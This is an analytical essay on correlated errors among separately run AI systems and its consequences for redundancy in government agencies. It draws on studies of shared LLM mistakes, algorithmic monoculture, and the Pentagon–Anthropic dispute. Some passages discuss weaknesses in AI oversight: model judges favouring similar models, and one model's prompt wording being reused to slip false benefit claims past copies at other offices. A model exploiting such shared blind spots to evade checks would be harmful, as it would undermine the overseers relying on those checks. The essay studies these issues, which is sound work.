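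One objection to the experiment is that the programmers were students, but the most experienced of them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also wrote a program with several faults that others shared. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had involved. The two researchers had studied one small problem, and they said separate versions might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

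Later theorists explained how programmers who never meet can make the same mistakes. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) credits the main idea to Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who pointed out that some cases are harder than others for everyone. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails 5 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.25 percent of the time. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, which is 2.5 percent of all cases, or ten times as often, even if the two teams work in complete isolation.

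Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that two programs might fail together even less often than if their failures were independent, provided their teams work differently enough that what is hard for one is easy for the other. In Downer's example, Navy navigators fix a ship's position both by satellite and by its bearing to landmarks on shore, so a satellite fault will not also mislead the sailor who takes the bearings. Downer warns, though, that designers from similar professional cultures who face the same specification are likely to reach similar designs, and that even different designs may struggle in the same conditions.

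Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which use language models to write and run code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle that contains three points. They used the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger than necessary, for instance when the points lie almost in a line. Programs written in different languages by different agents often failed on exactly the same cases.

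The researchers still concluded that voting was useful. They formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group failed 131 times, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. This overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting also protected much better against a mistake peculiar to one program than against one that several shared. The groups that failed did so about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, which is close to the number of cases affected by the mistake about circles. In terms of the beta-factor model, voting removed most of the separate failures and left the shared ones.

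### When more protection makes things worse

In the beta-factor model, a useless backup wastes money but does no harm. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection can make a system less safe. He was responding to calls for more guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, and he identified three ways such measures can backfire.

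Adding a unit can also add a hidden cause of failure for the whole system. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An additional engine helps if the others stop, but it may also explode and destroy the plane. In Downer's simplified version, each engine fails on one flight in ten, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane, and the plane can fly on a single engine. The chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing every engine. The beta-factor model treats the shared cause as equally likely however many units there are, but here each unit makes it more likely. Similarly, each additional guard at a nuclear plant might secretly work for the attackers, and when six agencies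 can open the same tax records, a thief needs an accomplice in only one.

Redundancy can also lead people to shirk. Ting's model, in which agencies leave the work to each other, also applies to guards. Sagan pointed out that engineers had neglected this problem because redundant machine parts, unlike people, are not aware of each other.

Finally, people who feel safer may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. Researchers found that child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Sagan explained the Challenger launch the same way. Each booster joint had two O-rings, so the secondary ring would seal the joint if the primary leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Morton Thiokol supported a delay, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the secondary ring.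 None of them considered that the cold might stiffen both rings, as it did.

Others explain the decision differently. The presidential commission emphasized pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed a culture in which engineers accepted risks unless someone could prove them extreme. The managers' testimony supports Sagan in that they relied on the second ring, but it doesn't prove that they would have postponed the launch without one.

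*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force. Managers in the simulation hire more guards whenever security falls below the desired level. Without Sagan's effects, hiring closes the gap. When some new guards may be infiltrators, security improves at first and then declines, and managers respond by hiring still more guards, whom they are less able to supervise. Only the budget limits this hiring. Shirking wastes effort and makes infiltration more harmful. Overcompensation does not backfire by itself, but it leaves the system more vulnerable to a common-cause failure. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not that real guard forces behave this way. It also assumes that managers' capacity to supervise stays fixed as they hire, which makes decline much more likely.

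Bunn replied that Sagan had given a good reason to think carefully about guards, but no evidence that plants had too many. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force then never becomes worthless, and its peak effectiveness is higher than in Sagan's version. If the reduction is only 5 percent, a large force is almost fully effective.

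Bunn also argued that larger forces can make each guard more useful. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, but they might stay and fight if there were more of them. With more guards, a plant can require two people at every critical task, which makes it harder for one infiltrator to do much damage. Bunn wanted plants to settle the question with data from mock attacks, in which guards and pretend terrorists fight with harmless weapons. Sagan and Bunn agreed that the value of another guard depends on how guards affect one another, which neither Landau's formula nor the beta-factor model includes.

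### Why public bodies already err alike

Public bodies shared causes of error, including common training, long before any of them used AI. City planners in Ohio and Oregon may never meet but may have learned from the same textbook that a new road will relieve traffic, and the Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that putting them in separate offices does not make their errors independent. Salako and Strigini make a similar point about programmers, who often have a common education and use the same reference books. The common standards that Ostrom and colleagues saw cooperating administrators adopt are another shared cause of error.

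Agencies also share data. If a census misses many young children in a county, the school district will build too few classrooms, the health department will order too little vaccine, and the transit agency will plan too few buses. Comparing their forecasts might not reveal the error, because all three would be too low. A shared consultant can cause the same error in all three agencies, just as one crew left the O-rings off all three engines it serviced. Many agencies may also misread an unclear instruction from a higher government in the same way.

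Political pressure tends to push agencies in the same direction at the same time. According to the summary of Sagan's article, officials must show the public that they are doing something after a disaster, even when nobody yet understands the cause. If abusive parents kill a child and the story leads the national news, child protection agencies in many states may all start removing children from their homes more readily, without any order to do so. They would leave fewer children in dangerous homes (type II errors) but remove more children who were safe (type I errors), and officials who compared their state's record with its neighbors' would see nothing unusual.

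Agencies would still make some of the same errors even if they shared no training, data or advisers, because some cases are hard for everyone. An abusive parent who is skilled at hiding injuries may deceive a teacher, a doctor and a police officer. Each can call for an investigation separately, but that doesn't help a child whose injuries none of them notices.

Removing a shared influence can also do harm. Salako and Strigini report that Boeing decided against diverse application software for its 777 airliner because the teams would have had to work in isolation, and poorer communication could have made the whole system less dependable. They argue that shared influences often involve such a trade-off, since a correction sent to every team can improve each program while making them more alike.

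The beta-factor model can be used to weigh a drop in each agency's misses against a rise in the share of misses that have a common cause. Suppose three agencies each miss 20 percent of the cases they should catch, and 5 percent of these misses have a common cause. All three then miss the same case about 17 times in 1,000. Now suppose a shared training course halves each agency's misses to 10 percent. If the share with a common cause rises to 10 percent, all three miss a case about 11 times in 1,000, and the public is safer. If it rises to 20 percent, they all miss a case about 21 times in 1,000, and the public is less safe. Each agency's own miss rate would fall by the same amount in both cases.

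## How often do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

A language model that many agencies share could reduce each agency's misses but make the remaining misses more alike. Agencies could reduce this risk by buying from rival developers, but only if rival models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether they do mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

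### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models, many of them commercial, to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the answers of 349 models that anyone can download to a harder set of 12,032 questions. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the study looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer.

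When two models both answered a question in the first set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choices. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A city that used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing from their agreement.

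Models from the same developer matched 6.6 percentage points more often in the larger group and 2.2 points more often in the smaller one. Sharing an architecture, or basic design, added 7.6 points in the larger group. Among the 71 models, two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, after the researchers allowed for developer and architecture. A government that picks the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less variety than the number of developers suggests.

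The same researchers had 20 models rate resumes against job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model drawn at random from the 20, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom a model underrated had far fewer second chances than 20 separate firms would seem to offer.

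Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for their accuracy. If two independent models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly, they give the same answer about 81.3 percent of the time, nearly always because both are right. If they instead agree 90 percent of the time, the excess is 8.7 points out of a possible 18.7, which gives a score of about 0.46. The score is 0 for independent models and can reach 1 for identical ones. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

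Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Alibaba model marked a small Alibaba model as 71 percent correct and a Meta model as 67 percent correct, although the Meta model did better on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41). An agency that uses one model to audit another's decisions should expect the auditor to miss errors that both models make.

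### What a panel of models is worth

The effective number turns such correlations into a count of independent judges. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* to a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares in the answer they believe and the price shows the group's confidence. Ten agents running the same small model from Meta traded on questions about popular misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Running 5, 20 or 40 agents instead of ten made no clear difference.

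Copies of one model give different answers only because the software picks its words partly at random. When the researchers turned this randomness down, the correlation rose to 0.85. In a comparison of models from four developers, two agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, and two running different models had one of 0.40. Using different models therefore helped, but ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 would still be equivalent to only 2.2 independent agents.

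*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine commercial models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. It counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Together, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same accuracy. The three most similar pairs each matched models from different developers, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were the most alike.

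Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks. The comparison favors people, because the human answers also determined which answer counted as correct.

The newest models in these studies were no more independent than the older ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two agencies' tools each missed 8 percent of cases with that correlation, about 4.8 percent of cases would be missed by both, compared with 0.6 percent if the tools were independent. The second agency would still be a useful backup, but it would catch fewer than half of the first one's misses instead of more than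 nine in ten. The correlation estimate is rough because each model made only about 30 errors.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents running one small model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | 10 agents, at the correlation between different small models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
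| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from 3 developers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The last row shows that variety and accuracy can conflict. Leading models and small ones made largely different mistakes (a correlation of only 0.07), so mixing them produced the most independent panel. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the majority of the three leading models, because adding models with independent errors helps little if those models are often wrong.

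These studies disagree about the cause. Begin and colleagues blame preference training, in which developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. This step raised the correlation among copies of one small model from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a similar method, and the correlation among them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results may be right, because training can make one model more consistent with itself without making different models more alike.

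Of these tests, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is the closest to government work. When models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote sometimes discarded a correct answer. But Landau's argument doesn't require the majority to be right. If 14 offices misread a statute and one reads it correctly, a judge or a reporter can still see from the disagreement that someone has made a mistake.

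*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found that Claude and Gemini, the most alike in Kohli's panel, were nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.12. One group of models in the same study had an average correlation of 0.90. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, so a correlation measured on one kind of work is a poor guide to the correlation on another.

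### Forecasts

Many public decisions depend on forecasts, such as how many pupils will enroll or whether a river will flood. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Removing questions whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data left the correlation almost unchanged.

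Part of the 0.77 correlation comes from how Spiro defined an error, as the difference between the forecast and what happened. If two people give every event a 50 percent chance, both forecasts are 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors correlate perfectly even if neither reasoned badly. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

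AI systems may share errors most on unfamiliar events, where agencies most need a second opinion. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared forecasts by four Claude models and two Alibaba models on more than 2,000 events from Polymarket, a betting site. The correlation of their errors was 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended and 0.62 for later ones. The paper attributes this to the models all hedging toward how often such things usually happen when an event is unfamiliar. This is sensible, but it means they all miss the same surprises, as many human forecasters would.

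However, models and people do not miss all the same events. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared the errors of ten models with those of prediction-market prices, which mainly reflect human bets, and found correlations between 0.19 and 0.41. An agency that keeps its human forecasters may therefore keep a partly independent check on AI forecasts. That independence could shrink as models improve, since *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence that more accurate AI forecasts track the human consensus more closely.

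### Hard questions and tempting answers

Nikhil Garg, who worked on the first of these studies, later co-wrote a challenge to its method. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that judging whether models agree too much requires first deciding how much they should agree, which means choosing a baseline for independence and a set of models and questions.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which every model gets right, and 50 hard ones, on which each model guesses with an even chance of being right. Each model is wrong on about 25 questions. If those errors could fall anywhere on the test, two models would both be wrong on about 6 questions. Because the errors all fall among the hard questions, both are wrong on about 12 or 13. The correlation between their errors is 0.33, so nine such models are worth only about 2.5 independent judges, even though they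 have nothing in common except the test. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in separately written programs.

Counting only the questions that both models missed avoids this problem, but independent models can still agree often if one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose one of a question's three wrong options attracts 70 percent of wrong answers and the other two attract 15 percent each. Two independent models that both miss the question will choose the same wrong option 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent if the options were equally tempting. Much of the 60 percent agreement that Kim and colleagues found could come from tempting options, if most questions had one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that accounts for how often the other models choose the same wrong answer.

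Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the earlier data using a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is, and they applied it to every answer option. The excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

Their second experiment points the other way. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost independent, because the method treated every question they all missed as simply hard. Adding other developers' models showed that some of those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's. Jo and colleagues concluded that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is strongest. They could not tell whether the commercial models' shared mistakes reflected anything beyond question difficulty, but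 the downloadable models clustered by developer, which they took as evidence of some monoculture.

Several of the other studies tried to rule out question difficulty as the reason models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli used disagreement among people as a measure of difficulty, and it explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 13.5 percent with finer categories. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of small models as the measure, and the correlation among leading models stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This last test is limited because small and leading models mostly fail on different cases, so the small models' errors are a poor guide to what is hard for the leading ones.

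Models can also appear to share gaps in knowledge when their errors come from simpler habits. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and traced the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern depended on a single small model.

The dispute over the baseline makes little difference to a resident who needs one of three agencies to notice a danger, because a case that all three miss goes unnoticed whatever the reason. The baseline does matter when a government decides whether to adopt AI. If the cases are hard for everyone, the agencies' own staff would have missed them too, and the AI has not made the public worse off. The useful baseline is how often those staff would have made the same mistakes without AI, which none of these tests of models measures.

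### Do people take on the errors?

Shared errors in the models harm public decisions only if officials act on them. Spiro looked for signs that models influence human forecasts in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward what the models would later predict, but they also moved toward what actually happened. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it cannot rule out a modest influence. Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best model's, which gave them little reason to copy it.

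Spiro then compared the topics on which people and models were overconfident. These matched closely before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87, but the match disappeared afterward. With only five topics, both results could be due to chance. If the early match is real, the models probably learned these biases from human writing. Officials who consult them would then often see existing human errors confirmed and seldom encounter new ones.

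Seeing an AI's wrong diagnosis may lead physicians to repeat it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, some physicians saw an AI's suggested diagnosis and others did not. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 percent) for those who did not see it. The difference could be chance. The 40 percent rate without the suggestion suggests that many of the shared errors came from misleading cases and not from the AI.

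In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors read breast images alongside an AI's risk estimate. In cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to follow a wrong estimate 19.4 percent of the time. An audit of their readings alone would have missed this effect.

AI advice can also stop officials from admitting that they don't know something, a warning that agencies rely on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in experiments that access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, so they answered more questions and got fewer right. Paying them for accuracy helped only partly.

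AI advice can also improve accuracy. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024), a well-designed assistant improved forecasters' accuracy by 41 percent over a weaker model that gave no forecasts. An assistant designed to be overconfident still improved it by 29 percent. Both figures exclude one unusual question. Officials who follow a good assistant may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of them in common.

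The evidence on courts is more reassuring. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges apparently often don't follow the tools. They may respond differently to a language model, since it can give reasons as well as a score.

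### From test questions to public decisions

Every model in a benchmark gets the same question in the same words. Two cities would describe their problems differently and supply their own records, which might make their models' errors less alike. When Kohli reworded the instructions, the effective number hardly changed, but all nine models got the same new wording each time, so the test does not show what happens when each agency writes its own.

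Most of these tests are also multiple choice. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that people mainly use models to produce free text, for which researchers still lack good measures of similarity. A model that drafts housing plans can leave the same consideration out of every city's plan without choosing a wrong answer. Some decisions have no right answer. If ten models all advised ten towns to close their smallest school, no benchmark would count an error, even though the towns would have lost the range of opinion they might otherwise have had.

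Benchmarks also tend to collect difficult questions, while most of an agency's work is routine. Models may seldom fail on an ordinary building permit, so they might make the same mistakes only in the few unusual cases where a second opinion matters most. A test on ordinary files could easily include none of those cases.

An agency could learn more by running several models on its own closed cases. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items, so the test need not be large, but the agency must know the right answer in each case. A building department can find out whether a structure it approved met the code, but a child protection agency can seldom find out whether a child it removed would have been safe at home.

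## Why do separate public bodies adopt the same AI, and how far has this gone?

Errors shared by models can spread through a government only if its agencies depend on the same systems. Agencies can share a general level of AI capability, a model, a supplier, or the training data behind different models. Each kind of sharing spreads different failures, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

### What agencies can share

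Agencies share a level of capability when their AI systems can do about the same things, even if the systems come from rival developers. These agencies will all fail on cases that no current system can handle. For example, if a nephew has pressured an elderly woman into signing over her house and nothing in the paperwork hints at it, no model that reads only the paperwork can detect the pressure. Human clerks with the same file would probably miss it too.

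Agencies share a model when they run copies of one trained system, and every copy has the same weaknesses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A state health department that sent similar prompts to the same version would probably have gotten similar refusals. A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong forecast that both agencies share. Someone who found wording that gets a false benefit claim past one office's model could also use it at other offices that run copies of it.

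Agencies that share a supplier can face the same outage, price increase or change in the rules of use at the same time, even if they run different models. An outage is obvious, but an update can change how a model treats borderline cases without any official deciding that it should. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that some updates amount to amending the rule an agency applies, and that the law should require a new process for them.

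A supplier's control over a model after a sale depends on where the model runs. The California court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Changing it requires replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use. A city that uses a commercial chatbot over the internet is therefore more exposed to its supplier's decisions than the Pentagon was.

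Developers also train their models on much of the same public text. If thousands of web pages repeat an outdated limit on lead in drinking water, models from three developers may all give the outdated figure. A city that signs with a second developer protects itself well against an outage, but much less against a mistake that both models learned from the same pages.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

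Agencies can converge on one system without anyone planning it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows how separate decision makers can each have a good reason to adopt the same algorithm and all end up worse off. Their model describes firms hiring workers, but it applies just as well to two cities that each want to hire one engineer from the same applicants.

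Each applicant has a true value that neither city can see. Each city can have its own staff rank the applicants or buy a ranking from the same algorithm. The two staffs make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both cities the same ranking. One city, chosen at random, hires the top applicant on its list, and then the other city hires the highest remaining applicant on its own list.

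Suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0. Each city's staff rank the best applicant first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59 percent of the time. The table gives the average value of the engineer a city hires under the Mallows model, a standard statistical model of rankings. In this model, each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the staff and 2.15 for the algorithm.

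| A city that uses | gets, if the other city uses its staff | gets, if the other city uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| its own staff | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each city gets a better engineer by using the algorithm, whatever the other city does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 6.17, less than the 6.21 it would have averaged if both had relied on their staff.

The city that hires second bears the loss. The city that hires first gains from the algorithm, as the average value of its hire rises from 7.14 to 7.33. The second city has to take the algorithm's next choice, who is worth 5.00 on average. If both cities had relied on their own staff, the second would have hired someone worth 5.27 on average, because a separate ranking sometimes finds a strong applicant whom the first ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which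 every driver chooses to use a new road and every trip becomes slower.

They proved that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either ranking is better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking. A new ranking is then more useful than going further down an old one. The other condition is that a city hiring second does better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker competitor leaves better applicants behind. If both conditions hold, then however good the staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both cities will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

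Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three applicants if employers' random errors in judging each one follow a bell curve. But in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of rankings, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples with 15 applicants, the employer that hires second does better with its competitor's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. The value of independence therefore depends on the kind of mistakes people make, and those would have to be measured.

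The paradox also requires an algorithm only slightly better than the staff. In the example with three applicants, it appears only if the algorithm puts the best one first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Below that range, one city would do better to keep its staff, and above it, both cities gain by sharing the algorithm. The losses can also be small. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example with three firms, the average hire was worth about 0.551 when all of them used the algorithm and 0.552 when none did. In an example with two firms, the loss was about 4 percent.

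Later work mostly finds modest losses as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a limit on the loss in a closely related model and concluded that monoculture "is not that bad." Kleinberg and Raghavan had warned that no such limit exists in general, because if a bad hire does more harm than good, sharing an algorithm can turn an overall gain into a loss. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg suggested in 2024 that monoculture could be arbitrarily worse than a variety of algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that the loss is modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the common algorithm.

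The same critique makes a stronger point in favor of sharing. A shared algorithm can combine the estimates of many separate ones, so that each decision uses everything the firms know between them instead of the small part that one firm's own algorithm would use. In the critique's simulations, this kind of shared system did better than separate ones. The improvement depends on the combined estimates making different mistakes, so it would be smaller for a panel of language models that make similar ones.

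Most public agencies also don't compete for the same applicants. If two cities each review their own building permits, one city's choice of algorithm doesn't directly affect the other's decisions, and a more accurate algorithm improves both on average. The paradox therefore gives little reason to expect shared AI to make routine decisions worse, but it does show why officials who each choose sensibly may not produce the mix that suits the public. A city that keeps independent reviewers pays for them itself, while its neighbors' residents get part of the benefit because they can compare a second opinion with their own city's. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren gave almost the same explanation in 1961 for why cities spend too little on clean air.

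Kleinberg and Raghavan also computed the best choices for five employers that hire in a known order. When the algorithm was more accurate than people, the first employer always did best to use it. Among the other four, every possible combination of some using the algorithm and others using staff was best at some level of accuracy. So employers that weigh both accuracy and independence may not all adopt the algorithm, though public agencies also face other pressures.

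### How one model reaches many agencies

Security reviews limit the choice of suppliers. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get clearance to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, also authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. These reviews protect the public, but agencies were in a hurry because the White House budget office told them in April 2025 to "accelerate" their use of AI, and an agency in a hurry will choose from the few suppliers that have already passed.

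Common contracts then make the approved products cheap. The GSA negotiated favorable prices for the government under the OneGov program, though Defense One (2026) notes that many of the rates were temporary. In August 2025 the GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. One negotiation probably costs taxpayers less than a hundred separate ones. But if many agencies build their work around a product at an introductory rate, they may all face the same price increase when that rate ends.

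An agency can also acquire a model without choosing one. Defense contractors sell the government products that contain Claude or were made with it. When the government banned Anthropic's products, the law firm Taft, in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, advised contractors to look for Claude in other companies' software as well as their own. Some contractors evidently did not know where it was, and their government customers probably knew even less.

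The 2025 federal AI inventory, which Caputo cites, lists 3,611 uses, including 445 that the government classes as high-impact. These counts don't measure concentration, since the 445 uses might depend on forty models or on four. The court record is better evidence of how widely agencies used a single supplier. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By February 2026, parts of at least ten other departments and agencies had also used it, including State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and NASA. The record does not show how much of their work Claude did.

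Separate branches of government have also chosen from a short list. TechRadar reported that the Senate had approved Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so the three products may not be three independent sources of advice. The State Department now relies on an OpenAI model too, so a Senate aide who checks the department's work may use the same developer's models as the diplomats who did it.

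### The Anthropic dispute

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested what happens when a supplier to many agencies falls out with one of them. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

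In January 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" term. This would put all the military's AI suppliers under the same rule, even where their own policies differed. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning that its products endangered national security, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as a necessity.

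Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the GSA suspended it on a platform that serves other agencies. Within a week, Treasury, Veterans Affairs and others had followed. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pulled Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize it. Congress set up both commissions to be partly independent of the president, but they responded to his order much as the cabinet departments did. In June the Supreme Court ended the 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of such agencies from being fired by the president, which leaves them less room to refuse a similar order in the future.

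Most offices seem to have replaced Claude quickly and chosen much the same replacements. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) describes three departments joining the military in directing staff to rivals such as OpenAI and Google. The State Department moved its in-house chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. According to TechRadar, this left the chatbot with information only up to May 2024. Employees who had built their own assistants on Claude had to move them to another approved model by March 6, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026).

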